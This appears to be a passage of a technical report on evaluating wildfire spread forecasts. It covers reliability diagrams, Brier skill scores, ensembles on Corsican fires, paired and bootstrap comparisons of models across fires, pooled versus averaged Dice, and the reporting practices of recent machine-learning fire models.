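A probability forecast is reliable if events happen as often as it predicts. Of all the ground given a 20% chance of burning, about 20% should burn. To check this, the analyst groups cells by predicted probability and plots the share of each group that burnt against that probability. Points below the diagonal mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low.

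A second plot shows how often the forecast used each probability, and so how sharp it is. Both plots are needed because a forecast can be reliable but useless. On the 10,000-hectare map, giving every cell a 4.5% chance of burning would be perfectly reliable but wouldn't help anyone decide where to send a crew.

The Brier score combines these qualities:

**Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty**

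Resolution measures how well the forecast separates ground that burns often from ground that burns rarely. Uncertainty depends only on the share of the map that burnt. On the 10,000-hectare map, our example has a reliability error of 0, a resolution of 0.0205 and an uncertainty of 0.0430, which gives the Brier score of 0.0225.

An analyst needs many fires to judge whether forecast probabilities are reliable. If a 600-hectare flank has a 20% chance of burning because the wind might change, all of it may burn or none of it, and either result looks wrong on the reliability diagram. Allaire and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their Brier score averages over places within one fire, whereas its original use was for repeated events.

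### Ensembles on seven Corsican fires

Allaire, Filippi and Mallet (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of an ensemble of wildland fire simulations*, tested probability forecasts on seven fires that burnt in Corsica between mid-2017 and early 2018. They ran the simulator ForeFire 500 times for each fire, randomly varying the weather, the fuel, the ignition point and the start and end times. They shifted the wind direction by up to 60 degrees either way and multiplied or divided the wind speed by up to 1.5. The weather came from forecasts that were, or could have been, available at the time.

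The blank-map column in the table gives the share of the map that burnt, which is also the Brier score for predicting no fire. The skill scores use the constant-probability forecast as their reference.

| Fire | Observed area | Mean simulated area | Brier score | Blank map | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiatra | 494 ha | 366 ha | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.32 |
| Calenzana | 119 ha | 135 ha | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.27 |
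| Sant'Andrea di Cotone | 1,234 ha | 2,653 ha | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.19 |
| Olmeta di Tuda | 2,118 ha | 5,744 ha | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.06 |
| Ville di Paraso | 1,311 ha | 1,600 ha | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.02 |
| Nonza | 1,612 ha | 17,972 ha | 0.164 | 0.027 | −5.32 |
| Ghisoni | 525 ha | 26,801 ha | 0.352 | 0.033 | −9.99 |

Allaire and colleagues warn against reading Calenzana's Brier score of 0.027 as excellent, because only 4% of the map burnt. The skill score of 0.27 describes the forecast more fairly. Ville di Paraso is a clearer example, because its Brier score of 0.031 is close to Calenzana's but barely better than the 0.032 a blank map would have scored.

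The Ville di Paraso ensemble got the size of the fire nearly right, so most of its error was in position. It gave part of the fire's eastern side almost no chance of burning. The team had to use the previous day's weather forecast, and thought a stronger eastward wind component would have improved the result.

The forecasts for Nonza and Ghisoni clearly failed, with simulated fires about 11 and 51 times too large on average. The score for Ghisoni understates the error. Judging by the burnt share, its map covered about 16,000 hectares, less than the average simulated fire, so much of the excess fell outside the map and was not scored. The team also stopped any simulation that ran for more than 30 minutes, which left 324 of the 500, and notes that the longest runs usually produce the largest fires.

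Reliability was most encouraging for the Calenzana fire, where the forecast probabilities matched the observed frequencies well up to about 60%, but less well above that. However, this fire was the smallest and the shortest, at about an hour, so it is weak evidence about forecasts for a whole afternoon.

The team used a rank histogram to check whether the real fire was consistent with the simulated ones. Suppose 3 of 10 simulations burn a cell that didn't burn in the real fire. The observation ties with the other seven simulations, so its rank could be anything from 0 to 7, and each of those ranks gets an eighth of a point. If the real fire is consistent with the simulations, adding up the points over the map should give a roughly flat histogram. At Olmeta di Tuda and Sant'Andrea di Cotone, the low ranks had too many points, which showed over-prediction that the team found less obvious on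 the maps.

Unburnt land also makes forecasts look better on this test. If a cell burns in neither the simulations nor the real fire, the observation ties with every simulation and adds the same amount to every rank. The more of these cells the map includes, the flatter the histogram looks. The reliability diagram is less affected, because these cells change only the group with the lowest probabilities.

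The seven fires aren't a completely fair test of forecasting. The team chose each simulation's end time afterwards, partly from news reports and satellite detections. ForeFire also didn't model firefighting, so the team argues that some over-prediction may be preferable. They consider the Chiatra forecast poorer than its top score suggests because it gave very low probabilities to part of the south of the fire. The weather model had failed to predict strong winds that a nearby station recorded.

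Fast machine-learning models are making much larger ensembles practical. In *A probabilistic approach to wildfire spread prediction*, Yu, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) averaged repeated predictions from a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates varied outcomes. In the area of California's Chimney fire, the averaged prediction had a mean squared error of 0.0053, compared with 0.0143 for a network of the same design that made a single prediction. Both errors were measured against the output of a simplified fire simulator rather than a real fire.

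More simulations reduce only the sampling error. With 500 runs, Allaire and colleagues could be at least 95% confident that a cell's estimated probability was within 0.061 of the value that unlimited runs would give. By the same formula, 200 runs give a margin of about 0.10. Neither margin accounts for errors in the wind forecast that the random changes don't cover.

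## Comparing models over several fires

Some fires are much easier to forecast than others, so a model's average score depends heavily on the choice of fires. In the Canadian next-day test, Ettahri and colleagues scored the neural network U-Net in eight provinces and territories. Its area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR) was 0.192 in Alberta and 0.357 in Manitoba. A second model, OlmoEarth, scored 0.187 and 0.347. U-Net did slightly better in both provinces, but comparing its Alberta score with OlmoEarth's Manitoba score would make OlmoEarth look far better.

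### The same fires and the same inputs

To claim that one model is better than another, an analyst has to run both on the same fires, from the same starting perimeters, with the same weather and fuel data. If one model gets the observed wind and the other gets a wind forecast, the difference in their scores mostly reflects the difference in wind data.

Even a careful benchmark can test models on different fires. In the hardest Canadian test set, the models that use one day of data were tested on 1,425 samples from 56 fires. The models that use three days were tested on 1,179 samples from 52 fires, because they need fires with at least four consecutive days of observations. The best three-day model had an AUC-PR of 0.259, and the best one-day model had 0.192.

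The missing samples probably don't explain that gap, because they come mostly from the first days of each fire, when the one-day model did better than its own average (0.213). Scoring the one-day models again on the 1,179 shared samples would show whether they do. Any remaining gap would still reflect both the extra data and the different network designs.

### Paired differences

Once both models have run on the same fires, the analyst subtracts one score from the other for each fire. Suppose two models get these Dice scores:

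| Fire | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.677 |
| Model B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.637 |
| Difference | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.040 |

The scores range from 0.37 to 0.91, but model A wins on every fire by a similar amount. A 95% interval for its average lead is:

**Mean difference ± t × s/√n**

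Here n is the number of fires, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a multiplier that is 2.57 for six fires and falls towards 1.96 as n grows. With s = 0.014, the interval runs from 0.025 to 0.055, so A's lead is clear. If the analyst ignored the pairing and treated the two means as coming from different fires, the interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.28.

Real differences usually vary more from fire to fire. Shaddy's team compared a neural network with a support vector machine on four California fires. The network's Dice minus the support vector machine's was 0.03, −0.02, 0.07 and 0.01. The average difference is 0.02 and the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.08, so we can't tell from these four fires which method has the higher Dice in general.

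The interval narrows slowly as more fires are added. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, an interval of ±0.04 requires about 25 fires and one of ±0.02 requires about 100.

### Counting fires instead of cells

A 1,000-hectare fire fills 16,000 cells on a 25 m grid. If an analyst treats each cell as a separate trial, a POD of 0.80 has a confidence interval of about ±0.006. Halving the cell width would halve that interval without adding any observations of the fire. A wind error can shift a whole flank, so thousands of cells may amount to one piece of evidence.

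For a score that isn't a simple average, the analyst can use the bootstrap:

1. draw fires at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original;
2. calculate both models' scores on that sample and subtract;
3. repeat a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

When the analyst draws a fire for a bootstrap sample, all its days, grid cells and rotated copies stay together. With only five or six fires, the bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow, and reporting the difference between the models for every fire is more honest.

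Machine-learning papers often use "±" for something other than variation between fires. In the Canadian results, it is the standard deviation over three training runs that started from different random numbers. It shows how much the score varies with those numbers, and it could be tiny even if the model would score quite differently on another 52 fires.

### A baseline that the score treats fairly

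The comparison also needs a simple baseline forecast on the same fires, such as no growth or even growth on every side. The score has to treat the baseline and the models alike, which AUC-PR may not do. On the hardest Canadian test set, a forecast that grows the fire by one cell on every side has an AUC-PR of 0.144, compared with 0.102 for the neural network Swin-U-Net.

This result, which looks bad for the network, seems to come from the way the software calculates the area under the precision–recall curve. A yes/no forecast has only one precision and one recall, here 0.058 and 0.227, so it gives a single point instead of a curve. If one straight line joins that point to a precision of 1 at zero recall, and another joins it to a precision equal to the burned share of the map at full recall, the area under the two lines is 0.143, almost exactly the published figure. Most of that area lies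 under the first line, which no threshold could produce. Adding up the area in steps, a common alternative, gives the baseline about 0.015.

Dice avoids the problem because it needs only one point on the precision–recall curve. It is 0.16 for Swin-U-Net and 0.09 for the simple-growth baseline, so the learned models' advantage is larger than it appears from the AUC-PR column.

### Five fires behind one average

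In their 2025 test on five fires, Shaddy and colleagues report a mean POD of 0.83 and a mean FAR of 0.20. These scores are for reconstructions from satellite detections, not forecasts. Dividing POD by 1 − FAR (0.83/0.80) gives an area bias of 1.04, which suggests that the network's misses and false alarms were well balanced. The scores for each fire are below, with the last three columns calculated from POD and FAR. Misses and false alarms are in hectares per 1,000 hectares burnt.

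| Fire | Dice | POD | FAR | Misses | False alarms | Area bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobcat | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 90 | 320 | 1.23 |
| Tennant | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 430 | 117 | 0.69 |
| Oak | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 100 | 171 | 1.07 |
| Barnes | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 130 | 290 | 1.16 |
| Williams Flats | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 80 | 175 | 1.10 |
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 166 | 215 | 1.05 |

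No fire in the table has balanced errors. On four fires, the false alarms cover 1.7 to 3.6 times the area of the misses. At Tennant, the misses cover 3.7 times the area of the false alarms and account for more than half of the total missed area in the table. Without Tennant, the averages would be 100 hectares of misses and 239 hectares of false alarms.

The figures suggest that the network usually draws the fire somewhat too large, but once drew it much too small, when there was a long gap in the satellite data. Shaddy and colleagues instead infer that the model has no obvious bias, because the two kinds of error are "fairly equal in size" in most cases. At Oak, the two differ by only 7% of the burnt area, which could well look equal on a map.

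Five fires are too few to confirm that tendency either. Five tosses of a fair coin give at least four heads or at least four tails 37.5% of the time. The mean Dice of 0.81 is also uncertain, with an interval from about 0.71 to 0.91. The team chose these US West Coast fires partly because they still fitted inside a 12.8 km square after 48 hours, so the mean applies to fires like them.

### Averaging scores or pooling areas

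An analyst can combine fires by averaging their scores, or by adding up their hits, misses and false alarms and calculating one score from the totals. Suppose two models forecast the same two fires and get the total area of each one right:

| | Dice, 10,000 ha fire | Dice, 100 ha fire | Mean Dice | Pooled Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.945 |
| Model B | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.815 | 0.928 |

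When the predicted area equals the burned area, Dice is the share of the fire that the forecast hit. Model A therefore hit 9,500 hectares of the large fire and 40 of the small one, or 9,540 of the 10,100 hectares burned. Its pooled score is higher than model B's, although its mean score is lower. If model A had missed the small fire altogether, its pooled score would still be 0.941.

Of the 80 Corsican fires that Filippi and colleagues simulated, the ten largest make up 61% of the total burnt area and the 40 smallest make up 6%. A pooled score would therefore mostly reflect the ten largest fires, while an average of the per-fire scores would give half its weight to the 40 smallest.

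Pooling the fires suits someone who needs a season's smoke or total burnt area. An agency that wants to know how the model will do on its next fire would do better to average the scores of individual fires, because most fires are small. Filippi and colleagues kept fires of under a hectare in their test for this reason. But the average also depends on the mix of fire sizes, since a given edge error worsens a small fire's score more than a large one's, as Stephens and colleagues found for floods. Publishing both the pooled and average scores, with the averages split by fire size, avoids most of the confusion.

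Daily data have a similar problem. The easiest Canadian test set has 16,052 samples from 304 fires, an average of about 53 per fire. If every sample counts equally, a fire that burns for two months has far more influence than one that lasts a week.

### Four spread models on 80 Corsican fires

The Corsican study is a good model for a fair comparison. Filippi and colleagues ran four formulas for the speed of a fire front on all 80 fires, which made 320 simulations:

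- the "3%" rule moves the front at 3% of the wind speed, whatever the vegetation or slope;
- the Rothermel model, which many American fire tools use, combines a heat balance with measurements from wind-tunnel experiments;
- the Balbi model treats the flame as a tilted panel that heats the fuel ahead of it;
- the non-stationary Balbi model also takes account of the depth and curvature of the front.

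The team ran every formula in the same program with the same terrain, fuel and ignition points. They took wind readings from the nearest of 12 weather stations and held the wind constant for the whole fire. They did no tuning and kept the bad results, because an agency making a quick first forecast would get bad results too.

They plotted the scores in two ways. One plot sorts each model's 80 scores separately from worst to best. This shows the spread of each model's scores but not which scores came from the same fire. Suppose model A scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on four fires, and model B scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A's sorted curve lies above B's at every point, yet B did better on three of the four fires. The other plot puts the fires in the same order for every model, so each fire's four scores stay together.

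Both plots gave the same ranking on Dice, Jaccard and kappa. The non-stationary Balbi model came first, Rothermel second, the ordinary Balbi model a close third and the 3% rule last. The leader was best on most fires, though the scores varied widely from fire to fire. (Arrival time agreement, which suffered from the assumed 24-hour durations, put Rothermel first.)

Even the best model on each fire often scored poorly. The study lists the highest Jaccard index that any of the four models reached on each fire. The median of these values is about 0.27, equivalent to a Dice coefficient of 0.42, even though the best model for each fire was chosen with hindsight. The best forecast reached a Dice coefficient of 0.80 on only one fire, at Oletta in August 2004.

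The lead of the winning model is also smaller on some measures than on others. Filippi and colleagues give two frequencies for all the fires together, which correspond to POD and 1 − FAR. The last two columns follow from them approximately:

| Model | POD | FAR | Dice | Area bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary Balbi | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 1.41 |
| Rothermel | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.16 |
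| Balbi | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.40 |
| 3% rule | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

On these figures the top two models score almost the same, and the non-stationary model gets its higher POD partly by predicting a larger burned area. The over-prediction occurred even though each simulation was meant to stop at the observed area. The program checked the area only every seven minutes, and in that time a fast-spreading simulation could far exceed the area of a very small fire.

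Some of the 80 fires are not independent. Six of them burnt on 1 July 2003, and the study lists only three different wind readings for those six, so one wrong reading could spoil several simulations. The ordinary Balbi model's best result on each of the five scores came from a fire on that day. A confidence interval for the model ranking should therefore come from resampling whole days rather than individual fires.

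The ranking also applies only to the model versions and inputs tested. The Rothermel model came second when it included a recent limit on the effect of strong winds, but without that limit it did consistently worse than the ordinary Balbi model. The team warns that errors in the inputs may have offset faults in the model at Oletta, where the Balbi simulation fitted very well. The ranking is good evidence about which model to use with rough, automatic inputs, but the order could change with accurate local winds.

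### When the score decides the winner

In the 2014 study, two different models came first depending on which of the five scores was used. Flood modellers have studied the choice of score more systematically. Travert, Boyaval and colleagues tested 28 measures on one flood of the Garonne, in south-west France, in February 2021 (*Evaluation of Performance Measures for Qualifying Flood Models with Satellite Observations*, 2024). They ran a flood model 4,000 times, varying the roughness of the floodplain, which slows the water.

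They then tested the measures by enlarging and shrinking the flood, shifting it by up to three pixels, rotating it and adding noise. They rejected any measure that didn't get steadily worse as the error grew. POD and FAR both failed the size test, since POD doesn't count false alarms and FAR doesn't count misses. Dice and Jaccard passed only partially because their scores change unequally for floods that are too large and too small. They also rejected the fractions skill score because it took too long to compute, though they accept that their code may have been inefficient.

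Eight measures passed every test. To rank them, Travert and colleagues drew the observed flood 100 times, each time with a different threshold for calling a pixel wet, and counted how often a measure chose the same simulation as the best match:

| Measure | Times it chose the same simulation |
|---|---|
| Normalised mutual information | 100 |
| Modified Hausdorff distance | 100 |
| Cohen's kappa | 96 |
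| Matthews correlation coefficient | 95 |
| Accuracy | 54 |

They kept the first four. Mutual information measures how much knowing one map reduces uncertainty about the other. The modified Hausdorff distance uses an average where the standard Hausdorff distance uses the largest distance. The Matthews coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no maps.

This ranking is based on consistency, so a measure that selected the same poor simulation every time would also get 100. Kappa ranks high but still depends on the extent of the map.

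According to the paper's abstract, the four top-ranked measures led to different values for the floodplain's roughness. It is hard to tell how much this matters, because the worked example uses only mutual information, for one of 92 zones. The journal version, *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Comparing Flood Models With Satellite Observations* (Travert, Boyaval and colleagues, 2025), covers 24 measures and again selects four, but its abstract omits the remark about different roughness values.

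An analyst could redraw the observed perimeter 100 times, moving it in and out within its mapping error, score both models against each version, and count how often each one wins. A model that wins only 55 times has no real lead on that fire. Choosing the main score before running the models prevents anyone from picking the score that favours their own model.

### What new systems report in 2026

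The Canadian benchmark has one of the larger tests, with 743 fires across three sets. It reports precision, recall and AUC-PR on new growth only, for both the models and simple baselines. The main results don't include area bias, but readers can calculate it by dividing recall by precision. On the set with unseen regions, the network U-Mamba had the best precision of the one-day models, at 0.334, but its recall was 0.228. It therefore predicted a total area about 68% as large as the observed growth.

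The main results don't include an interval based on fires. The averages over training runs also seem to hide a failure. A network that handles each type of data in a separate branch had a precision of 0.204 ± 0.176 and a recall of 0.239 ± 0.207 on the easiest set. We would get almost exactly these figures if one of the three runs predicted no fire at all and the other two had a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.36. Ettahri and colleagues rank this design last, but if so, its two working runs would have been about level with the model ranked just above it.

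The researchers work at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. According to the institute's announcement, *Using AI to predict where wildfires will spread tomorrow* (WebWire), the models still need field validation before anyone uses them for emergency forecasting.

Shaddy, Qin and colleagues report Dice, POD and FAR together for their 2026 emulator of WRF-SFIRE, which is better practice than reporting Dice alone. Any confidence interval for its 1,200 three-hour tests should use the 12 simulated fires as the sample size.

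Public announcements tend to report speed first. *Mila, federal researchers develop AI tool to better predict wildfire behaviour* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes a model that maps how likely land across Canada is to burn, and how fast and intensely. The model runs 800 to 3,400 times faster than the government's simulator, BurnP3+. The article gives no accuracy figure, only a government researcher's description of "imperfect approximations, but with high fidelity". Because the output includes probabilities, the most useful evidence would be a reliability diagram and a Brier skill score, first against BurnP3+ and then against real fires.

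A system from New York University is at an earlier stage. NYU Tandon's *A New Physics-informed AI Tool Aims to Predict Wildfire Spread* calls it a "digital twin" of an active wildfire, meaning a simulation that follows the real fire, and describes the testing so far as early. An agency considering any such system should ask how many real fires it has forecast, what information was available to it when it made each forecast, and how accurate simple growth forecasts were for the same fires.

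### A score sheet for one fire

Researchers could close most of these gaps by publishing one sheet for each model on each fire. Readers could then pair, average or pool the scores themselves. The sheet below is for the forecast from the start of the report, with invented details added. The forecast began from a mapped perimeter of 300 hectares, so 700 of the 1,000 hectares were new growth.

| Item | Entry |
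|---|---|
| Task | Forecast of a real fire from a mapped perimeter |
| Inputs | Weather forecast issued at 05:00; nothing later than 12:00 |
| Start | 12:00, 300 ha burnt, from an infrared flight |
| Time scored | 19:40, the time of the second infrared flight |
| Map preparation | Equal-area projection; islands filled in and spot fires kept on both maps |
| Whole fire | Hits 800 ha, misses 200 ha, false alarms 400 ha |
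| Whole-fire scores | Dice 0.727, POD 0.800, FAR 0.333, area bias 1.20 |
| No-growth forecast, whole fire | Dice 0.462 |
| Growth only | Hits 500 ha, misses 200 ha, false alarms 400 ha |
| Growth scores | Dice 0.625, POD 0.714, FAR 0.444, area bias 1.29 |
| Even growth to 1,200 ha, growth only | Hits 400 ha, Dice 0.500 |
| Defended ground | 60 ha of false alarms lie beyond a road that crews held; without them, whole-fire Dice is 0.748 and FAR is 0.298 |
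| Distance between perimeters | Mean 450 m; largest 1,800 m, at a false run up the northern valley |
| Arrival at the highway | Forecast 15:10, observed 15:50: 40 minutes early |
| Homes | 40 inside the observed perimeter, 36 of them predicted; 25 more falsely predicted |
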